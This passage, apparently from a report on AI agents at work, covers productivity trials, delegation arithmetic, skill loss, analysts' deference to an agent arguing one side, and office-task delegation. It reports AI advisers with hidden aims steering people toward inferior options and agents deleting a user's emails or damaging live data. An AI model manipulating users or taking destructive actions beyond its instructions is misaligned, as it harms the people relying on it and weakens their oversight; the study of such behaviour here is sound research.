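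The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

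The researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. If those shares held for every task, the 119 minutes would include about 11 minutes of reviewing and correcting and 5 of waiting, so faster models alone would not have removed the slowdown. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their prompting and reviewing time on code they didn't keep.

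The slowdown was larger on tasks developers knew better, and developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explained the following February why they no longer trusted the method. METR (2026) gave these estimates:

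| Developers | Work began | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speedup, but neither rules out a small slowdown. The larger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

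Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, while the other four take five hours each by hand and one hour each with AI. AI would cut the total from 32 hours to 16. If the developer submits only the first six, the experiment will show no effect. Some participants also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, this would make working by hand look faster than it was.

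METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take on tedious work. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

METR's other estimates are higher but less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and about three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes the new code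 is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

The newest result comes from a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, people couldn't hold tasks back. The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working by hand.

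The 19% slowdown therefore applies to developers who knew their code very well and were using early-2025 tools. Current agents very probably save such developers time, but none of METR's results reliably shows how much.

### When delegation saves time

A developer can't tell from an average speedup whether to delegate a particular task. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes 10 minutes to write the instructions and 25 to review the result, and in some fraction of cases, r, another 50 to repair it. The average is 35 + 50r minutes, so delegating saves time on average only if r is below 0.5.

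| Tasks that need repair | Average time with the agent | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 20% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 70% | 70 minutes | −10 minutes |

Each task takes 35 minutes if the agent's work needs no repair and 85 if it does. If 60% of tasks need repair, the agent adds five minutes per task on average, but the other 40% still take 25 minutes less than they would without it. A developer who remembers those tasks best could easily believe that the agent saves time.

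The calculation so far leaves out the agent's running time. If the agent runs for 20 minutes while the developer waits, the average rises to 55 + 50r minutes, and delegation saves time only if fewer than 10% of tasks need repair. If the developer does other useful work during the run, only the time spent switching between tasks is added. If switching takes five minutes, the average is 40 + 50r minutes, and delegation saves time as long as fewer than 40% of tasks need repair.

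A developer can use more of the waiting time by running several agents at once, but still has to instruct each one, review its work and make any repairs. At a repair rate of 20%, each task needs 45 minutes of attention, so the developer can fit ten tasks into an eight-hour day instead of eight, however many agents are running. Larger gains require tasks that take much less time to supervise than to do.

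METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, using a model to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. Estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times per person. The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR treats the savings estimates as a soft upper limit, because the model tended to overestimate the time by hand and people used Claude for some work they would otherwise have skipped.

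Some Anthropic staff consider how long a task will take to explain and check when deciding whether to use Claude. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another rarely used it for tasks of under ten minutes, which could take as long to explain as to do. On average, staff reported a 50% gain in productivity, but some spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or understand its code.

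Some of the work of supervision may fall to a colleague. If a colleague needs ten extra minutes to review the agent's code, the team saves time only when fewer than 30% of tasks need repair, even though the developer still saves time below 50%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this extra review work in records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the firms' software output rose less than coding productivity.

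Shortening the review can also take more time than it saves. Cutting it from 25 minutes to 10 saves 15 minutes per task, but if one more task in ten then goes out with a fault that takes three hours to fix later, the repairs add an average of 18 minutes per task. The arithmetic also treats every minute as equal, although developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found much of supervision mentally demanding.

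### Harder interventions with less practice

The repair rate and the review time both depend on the developer's skill, which may change as they delegate more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other systems where people supervise automatic controls. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who also has to take over when the automation fails. The operator therefore faces the hardest situations but gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work.

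Bainbridge argued that manual skills deteriorate without use. Operators also learn how a plant works by controlling it and seeing the results, so someone who only watches may not know enough to diagnose an unusual fault. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned while running it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. She noted the irony that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

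An agent might fix 95 of 100 bugs and leave the five hardest to the developer, but fixing some of the 95 might have taught the developer how the parts of the system fit together. At the hospital, someone who had once corrected payroll dates by hand would be more likely to wonder how a new date library handles midnight.

Anthropic's staff described the same worry, that using Claude well requires coding skills people may lose by relying on it. The company calls this the "paradox of supervision." One engineer explained that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot of code that is irrelevant to the fault but teaches you how the system works. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn this. Some staff now occasionally solve problems without Claude to stay in practice.

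Others were less concerned. One admitted to losing skills but said "I just don't need them anymore!", and another thought AI had helped them learn faster. The respondents work for the company that makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. The answers show what engineers worry about, but not whether their skills have declined.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with something new. The study, part of an Anthropic research programme, randomly assigned 52 people who regularly programmed in Python to work with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. The assistant, a chatbot running on GPT-4o, could read participants' code and write a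 complete solution, but participants had to put its code into their programs themselves.

Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI, covering concepts, reading code and finding errors. According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. (The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which was probably useful practice.

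The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

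| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
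| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who repeatedly relied on the assistant to debug were the slowest and scored the lowest. This suggests that asking for explanations protects learning, but participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The groups were also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

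Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less involvement than a chatbot. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested this more directly in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), with 54 computer-science students who built a small web game. They compared an agent that edited the students' code with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but did substantially worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted its edits automatically tended to understand less. Students still preferred the agent.

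The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they were building on a better first version. After adjusting for the quality of that version, Balepur and colleagues found that the students who had used the agent did worse. This adjustment is less convincing than the main comparison, because the agent had affected the quality of the first version.

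### Whether supervisors need the same skills

The most serious objection to these results is that supervising agents may not require the skills that people lose. Several of Anthropic's engineers compared agents to earlier programming languages that freed programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. Most programmers then lost a detailed understanding of memory, and most can do without it. A developer who delegates may instead need to be good at stating requirements, designing tests and judging risks, none of which the Trio quiz measured. In Anthropic's usage records, people who knew the subject of a task well got more out of Claude Code, whether or not they were skilled programmers.

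The objection is strongest for details of syntax, which Shen and Tamkin deliberately left out of the quiz. It is weaker for finding errors and understanding concepts, because a reviewer needs to do both. The comparison with programming languages also has a weakness, because programmers rarely have to check how a language manages memory, but they do have to check whether an agent has understood the task. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem that only someone with experience would recognise.

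Balepur and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, even when the agent had written it, so traditional knowledge was still useful. But the students answered the questions without seeing their full code, and some questions tested only whether they remembered what was in it, which a reviewer can look up. Students with the agent did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which are arguably the closest to what a reviewer has to work out.

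### What happens over months and years

A quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what people will remember a month later. The group without AI might forget most of what it learned about Trio, or the group with AI might catch up on its next project. Neither experiment tested Bainbridge's claim that experienced people lose skills they stop using, because both measured how well people understood something new. A better test would randomly assign developers to different ways of working for several months, then have them find faults in code that agents had written. It would probably run into METR's problem, since many developers would refuse to give up AI for that long. Even in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, which paid people to work without AI for about an hour, 25% to 35% of them used it anyway.

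Records of ordinary practice cover longer periods but lack random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to the major international contests, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The study found no such relationship among users who had been on teams for those contests. Among the newer users who reached the main university contest, those whose practice shifted more towards apparent AI use tended to perform better without AI. One explanation is that contests without AI select for people who use it to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising.

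## Whose judgment prevails: a randomized trial with 50 analysts

Even people who keep all their skills can defer to an agent, meaning they adopt its preferred option in a decision that was theirs to make. Deference is hard to measure in ordinary work because when a person and an agent agree, either may have influenced the other, or both may have reached the same view separately. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) solved this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by choosing the agent's preferences at random.

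Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, took part in the trial. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its farms. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

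The task involved four analytical decisions and the recommendation itself. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By their productivity, adjusted for other differences between them | By how much their productivity changed over time |
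| Which farms the estimate covers | All members | Only farms that joined the service |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not alter the data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

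### One of the decisions

An invented example shows how much the first decision can matter. Suppose the service raises the average yield by 6%, from 5.0 to 5.3 tonnes per hectare. The advisers also recommend better seed and more fertiliser, which raises costs from $1,000 to $1,040 per hectare. Yield per dollar then rises by only 1.9%, from 5.0 to about 5.1 kilograms. The service passes the board's threshold if the measure is yield per hectare, but fails if it is yield per dollar.

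Yield per hectare makes sense if the farms are short of land, and yield per dollar makes sense if they are short of money. A coin flip decided which measure each analyst's agent favoured, so some analysts would hear good arguments about land and others equally good arguments about cost.

### How 86% becomes 72 points

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would still have matched it about half the time, because a fair coin decided which option the agent favoured. The agent's effect is therefore measured by the difference between the two groups the coin created. If 86% of people choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other measure, the agent's preference has changed the share by 72 percentage points. In general, the effect is twice the rate of agreement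 minus one, which here is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

The formula also works if people have their own preference. Suppose 96% choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it and 24% do when it doesn't. People then agree with the agent 96% of the time in the first group and 76% in the second, an average of 86%, and the gap between the shares choosing yield per hectare is still 72 points.

If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin settled about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, people would have made the same choice either way, and the agent happened to favour that choice in half of them, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of agreement. The agent probably changed about 36% of decisions compared with what people would have chosen without its advice, because the coin would have matched their own choice in about half of the decisions it settled.

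Participants often let the agent's view prevail without discussion. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But passivity can't explain the whole effect, because even if participants followed the agent in all of those 39%, they must also have followed it in about three-quarters of the rest.

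When participants stated a position before the agent did, they switched 60% of the time if it disagreed with them. This was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, which implies a rate of about 7% when it agreed. The 60% is a rough figure because it rests on perhaps two dozen disagreements. The 50 participants made 200 analytical decisions and could have spoken first in at most about 46 of them, and random assignment would have made the agent disagree in about half of those.

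### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's preference had a smaller and less certain effect on the recommendation itself, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. With about 25 people in each group, 17 points is roughly four people, so the trial was too small to distinguish a moderate effect from none.

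The analytical decisions seem to have influenced the recommendation more. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations knowing only which options the agent had favoured on those four decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so knowing the coin flips gave about ten more correct predictions among the 50 participants. In the invented figures for the cooperative, an agent could largely determine the recommendation without ever mentioning it, by persuading the analyst to measure yield per dollar.

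This analysis was exploratory, and with so few participants a prediction rule can easily look more accurate than it is. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so there were only about three participants for each. A rule that predicted the most common recommendation among these participants for each combination would be right about three-quarters of the time even if the agent had no influence. Predicting the recommendations of new participants would be a much better test.

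The trial also measured how often analysts made recommendations that contradicted their own estimates, which is closer to an outright mistake. For example, an analyst might estimate a gain of 1.9% and recommend extending the service even though the board wants at least 3%. The agent's preference made these contradictions 23 points more common, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.110).

### What participants said afterwards

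Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick also reports that participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

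The paper's abstract leaves open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". Some press reports went further and concluded that the experts had not noticed the agent's influence. The experts' answers are weaker evidence of this than they seem. An analyst asked why they measured yield per hectare would naturally give a reason to do with land, even if a colleague had first suggested the measure. People can also reasonably call a conclusion their own once they have heard an argument for it and agreed.

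Still, professionals can deny that something influenced them when it did. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices in property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience relied on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted it, but the estate agents largely insisted they had used their professional judgment.

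Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence. Users' 70% share of planning decisions in Claude Code has a similar limitation, because users may make decisions that the AI first suggested.

### Whether the deference was a mistake

When both options are defensible, following the agent is not an error and can be sensible. An analyst might accept the agent's view on a question where experts disagree and spend the time saved checking the code. The agent also seems to have helped in other ways. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so the analyses without AI came from other analysts, who may have differed from the participants, but the gap is very large.

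Good reasons may also have persuaded people, but there were equally good reasons for the other option, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer it. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". A person who had weighed both cases should have reached the same conclusion whichever way the coin landed. Most didn't, so even if reasons persuaded them, chance largely determined which reasons they heard.

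This kind of deference is most worrying when many people use the same agent. In the trial, coin flips split the agent's preferences evenly between the options, but in ordinary use every copy of a model may prefer the same one. When the researchers didn't tell the agent which options to favour, it chose the same five in 91% of runs. Suppose ten teams study similar advisory services and, without AI, would split evenly between the two measures. Someone who read all ten reports would see that the answer depends on the measure. If the teams followed a shared agent at the rate found in the trial, eight or nine would use the same measure, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of this "false consensus", including in research on AI safety.

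That 91% is also the best answer to the objection that the agent was instructed to advocate. An agent without such instructions still has preferences but may argue for them less persistently, so people may follow it less than 86% of the time. A trial comparing agents with and without such instructions could measure the difference.

The setting probably also made deference more likely. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial used only one task and synthetic data, and that participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An analyst at a real cooperative would probably know whether its members were short of land or money, and would have to defend the choice to them. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much participants deferred, but with 50 people the trial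 could easily have missed moderate differences.

A smaller problem is that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun, according to KIberblick. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't later pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Late registration can't explain the main result here, because even if all 17 had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would still have followed it in about 79% of decisions, an effect of 58 points.

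### When there is a right answer

Most earlier research on how people use automated advice concerns questions with a correct answer. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Overreliance means accepting automated advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can count these errors only if they know the correct answer. The 86% in the trial measures influence, so it is not a rate of overreliance.

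An experiment published in September 2026 shows the difference. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options in ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Participants then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. One kind of adviser was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had both that aim and established techniques for influencing people.

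The advisers with a hidden aim shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. People who followed them had made a worse choice by the experiment's own standard, but an analyst who chose yield per hectare could not be judged wrong in this way. The advisers' aims also differed, since Herdağdelen and colleagues told their agent to be honest and gave it a defensible option to support.

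Expertise may help more with errors than with judgment calls. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. An expert who examines the output can find the error in an invalid solution, but a defensible choice of measure contains no error to find.

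Even skilled people can rely too much on a machine. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. But not everyone defers to AI. DIW Berlin (2026), a German economic research institute, reports that 372 Danish family doctors were less convinced by an AI diagnosis of urinary infection than by an equivalent rapid test. The doctors had an established test to compare the AI with, while most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial had not yet stated a view when the agent gave its own.

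In practice, people may not know whether they face a judgment call or a question with a right answer. At the hospital, upgrading every program and upgrading only billing both look defensible. If the agent favours upgrading everything and a developer agrees, the developer appears to be deferring on a matter of taste, but the choice is an error because of its effect on payroll.

### Recording one's own view first

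The simplest remedy is for people to write down which option they prefer, and why, before they ask the agent. KIberblick recommends this because the first proposal in a discussion often becomes an anchor that later proposals stay close to. A short note such as "yield per dollar, because members are short of cash" also lets the analyst test the agent's argument against their own reasoning.

The trial offers some evidence that this would help. Among people who had already taken a side, the agent's preference changed the final choice by 53 points, compared with 72 across all decisions. The improvement is modest, and part of it may be because people who spoke first already had stronger opinions. In large online experiments on investment choices, which did not involve AI, Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found that people are less willing to give up a choice once they are settled on an option.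 A preference that someone writes down only because a form requires it may not be settled in this sense.

A note is useful even if the analyst later changes their mind, because a colleague can see which decisions changed after the agent gave its view and ask about those first. Without a note, the finished report may look the same whether the analyst considered both options or heard about only one.

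### Showing both cases

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Either approach addresses the one-sidedness directly and doesn't rely on users remembering to ask. Turner thinks analysts can already get much of the benefit with a carefully written instruction file that tells the agent to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

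The trial did not include an agent that presented both sides, so the evidence for this remedy is indirect. An agent with a strong preference might also argue one side better than the other without anyone noticing. Researchers could test for this by keeping the coin flips, telling the agent to present both cases, and checking whether its hidden preference still predicted what people chose.

It may be better still to show how each choice changes the result. Turner wants to be able to explain this before he puts his name to an analysis. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run all of them quickly. If the estimated gain is above 4% in 15 of them, the analyst's choices hardly matter. If it is above 4% in eight and below 3% in the other eight, the recommendation depends on what the board values, and the board should know that. This method works even if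 the analyst finds the agent very persuasive, as long as somebody has listed the right options.

All of this takes time, and users may skip explanations they did not ask for. MIT IDE, the university's research initiative on the digital economy, mentions research presented by Renee Gosline that found well-placed friction (a deliberate pause or extra step) improves outcomes with little loss of efficiency. The placement probably matters, because users who face a pause at every small choice could soon treat it like a routine permission prompt.

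### Asking a second agent

A second agent can help find errors, but another copy of the same model is a poor check on a judgment call. If each run has a 91% chance of choosing the same five options, two independent runs will both choose them about 83% of the time, so the analyst would learn very little from their agreement about whether other experts would agree. A second agent that only looks for mistakes would also approve either measure of yield, since neither is a mistake.

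Agents vary more on other tasks. *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) found that instances of AI models working on the same problem produced substantially different estimates of causal effects. Their typical estimates were similar to those of human economists, but the economists produced more extreme ones. Running several agents may therefore reveal some of the uncertainty in a result but miss part of the range of estimates that people would produce.

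Telling the second agent to argue for whichever option the first one rejected would guarantee that the analyst heard a case for both. The trial did not test this arrangement, and the agent that argued better might end up deciding the outcome. But the arrangement would prevent what happened to most participants, who heard a good argument for one option and no defense of the other.

Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which choices need a person's independent judgment and allow time for it. A manager at the cooperative might have someone who knows the members' needs choose the measure, and leave the weighting to the analyst and the agent if both weightings give nearly the same result.

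## Delegation in office software: experiments and usage studies

An analyst who accepts an agent's choice can still change it before the board sees the report. But agents in office software also send messages, move meetings and update shared records, and other people may react to these actions before the user has reviewed them.

Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Move Thursday's meeting with the client to next week." The agent finds a free hour on Tuesday, changes the invitation and emails the client to explain that the manager has to present to another company on Thursday. The manager's calendar now looks fine, but the client has already bought a train ticket for Thursday, and the other company is one of the client's competitors.

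### How office work differs from coding

A user cannot take back an email once an outside client has read it, although some email programs hold messages for a few seconds or allow recall within one organisation. A coding agent usually changes files on the developer's computer, and colleagues receive the changes only after someone merges them. In office software, the nearest equivalent to an unmerged change is a draft. In 1999, for example, LookOut filled in an appointment but left the user to save it.

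The mistake also harms other people, such as the client, who never agreed to deal with an agent and cannot pause it. A permission prompt wouldn't have prevented the wasted train ticket, because it would have gone to the manager, who didn't know about the ticket either. The agent would have done better to draft a message asking the client which days were possible.

Software can also test very little of this work. A program can check that the room is free and that nobody has two meetings at once, but not whether the client will mind the change or whether the manager wanted to mention a competitor. A coding agent that breaks something often sees a failed test and tries again, whereas this agent would see only that the message had been sent.

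Office applications differ in how much version history they offer. A shared document usually keeps its earlier versions, but a calendar may show only a meeting's current time, and changing it back sends everyone another notice.

These are differences of degree. A coding agent can also damage live data, as Replit's did, and a great deal of office work, such as summarising a report, is easy to redo. It therefore makes sense to choose checks for each action. Hutchison (2026), in *AI Agent Safety*, would review a software design before it becomes code, because it is easier to change then, but would build confirmation into the step that sends an email. The manager's agent could then search the calendar and write the message freely, but could not send it until the manager had read it and had a good chance to spot the competitor's name. The check would also work if the agent lost an instruction,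 as Summer Yue's did before it deleted her emails. However, Anthropic is moving such checking from the user to a classifier by extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

### Managing a website by hand or through an agent

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) tested whether people keep the risky parts of office tasks for themselves when an agent could do them instead. In their experiment, 73 undergraduates managed the posts, user accounts and permissions of a website the researchers had built. Participants could make changes themselves through ordinary pages and forms, or ask a chat assistant running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to make them.

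One group of 23 people could use only the site's pages. A second group of 25 could use the pages or the assistant as they liked. A third group, also of 25, could use both, but the researchers told them to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Everyone did the same 16 tasks in the same order, such as writing a post, counting the users of a certain nationality and deleting an account. Whenever the assistant completed an action, the site opened the relevant page to show the participant the result.

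| Average per task | By hand | Both available | Agent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 48.2 seconds | 51.9 seconds | 46.6 seconds |
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |
| Page changes | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 |
| Scrolls | 10.50 | 7.87 | 8.44 |

The agent-first group clicked 43% less than the group working by hand, but the three groups' times did not differ reliably (p = 0.772). The times include writing the request, waiting for the assistant and checking what it had done, which probably used up much of the time people saved by clicking less.

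Dizon and colleagues conclude that speed is no reason to avoid the assistant. This is slightly too strong, because a moderate difference in speed could easily go undetected with groups of about 25 people. They also report no error rates, so the study cannot show whether the assistant changed the wrong record more or less often than people did.

Participants used the assistant little, sending an estimated 0.25 to 0.39 messages per task, depending on the kind of task. Use varied widely even within the agent-first group, where some people hardly used the assistant at all. A comparison in which people delegated every task might therefore have shown a larger difference in time, in either direction.

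### Whether people held back on risky tasks

The researchers classed reading and creating records as low-risk, and updating and deleting them as riskier. They expected people to use the assistant less as the risk rose. Participants sent the assistant 0.39 messages per task for reading, 0.35 for creating, 0.25 for updating and 0.39 for deleting. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and use did not consistently fall as risk rose.

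Dizon and colleagues rightly call this result inconclusive. Someone who asks to see a post before having the assistant delete it sends two messages instead of one, and so appears to delegate more than someone who has it deleted unseen. Participants also had little to lose, since the website existed only for the study. The ranking of tasks by risk may also be different at work. The study treated creating a post as low-risk, but on a company's live website a post with the wrong price could reach customers within minutes.

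People differed far more than tasks did. Differences between participants accounted for about half of the variation in messages, both before and after the researchers adjusted for group. Telling participants to rely on the assistant raised its use only modestly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, too, differences between developers explained much more of the variation in autonomy than differences between activities did. Dizon and colleagues suspect that some people are generally more inclined to trust machines, but they did not measure trust. Participants who quickly learned their way around the site would also have had less reason to ask for help.

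The researchers recommend that the agent's route include confirmations, previews and undo at least as strong as those on the ordinary pages. This is sensible even though the result on risk is inconclusive, because designers have no evidence here that users will hold back on their own. The advice against making delegation the default has weaker support. The researchers argue that if an explicit instruction can't get everyone to use the assistant, a default won't either. But people often keep default settings they would not have chosen, so a default could well have a larger effect than an instruction.

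### What "delegating consequential tasks" means

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reported in August that over half of the Claude conversations in an outside study involved people delegating consequential tasks. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) repeated the finding and said it came from a mixture of Claude.ai and Claude Code conversations.

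*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai's consumer plans between April 25 and May 9. It excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, so its results describe what people ask a chatbot to help with, which may differ from what they let an agent do.

Claude read each conversation and judged whether the task was reversible, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. It then placed the task in one of four tiers. The examples here are invented:

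| Tier | What it covers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private, reversible tasks that affect only the user | Tidying a personal to-do list | 20% |
| Operational | Internal tasks with moderate stakes | Writing the agenda for a team meeting | 24% |
| Consequential | Tasks that affect outsiders, are hard to undo, or could be costly internally | Asking a client to move a meeting | 44% |
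| High-stakes | Irreversible tasks, or those with major public, financial or legal impact | Drafting a contract | 12% |

The top two tiers add up to 56%, which is the "over half" in the announcement. That is a share of the conversations Claude could assess, and another 34% of conversations contained no task to act on. If the 56% excludes those, as Shao and colleagues imply, only about 37% of all conversations involved consequential or high-stakes work. The definition is also broad enough that rescheduling one meeting can count, because it affects someone outside the company.

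Shao and colleagues use "delegating" even more loosely, to mean bringing a task to Claude, whether or not the person gives up any control over it. They measured control separately and found that the person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked with little or no human input in 18.2%. The second figure is closer to what delegation means with an agent, although a chatbot's user still has to act on the answer.

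People left the most to Claude when they wanted office documents. Claude worked largely by itself in 58.7% of conversations about making slide decks, 53.3% about converting documents and 42.9% about making spreadsheets, compared with 4.9% about personal medical questions. Shao and colleagues say this is because errors in such documents are easy to catch and correct. That explanation is more convincing for slide decks than for spreadsheets, where a wrong formula can produce a believable total.

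### Whether people take more care as the stakes rise

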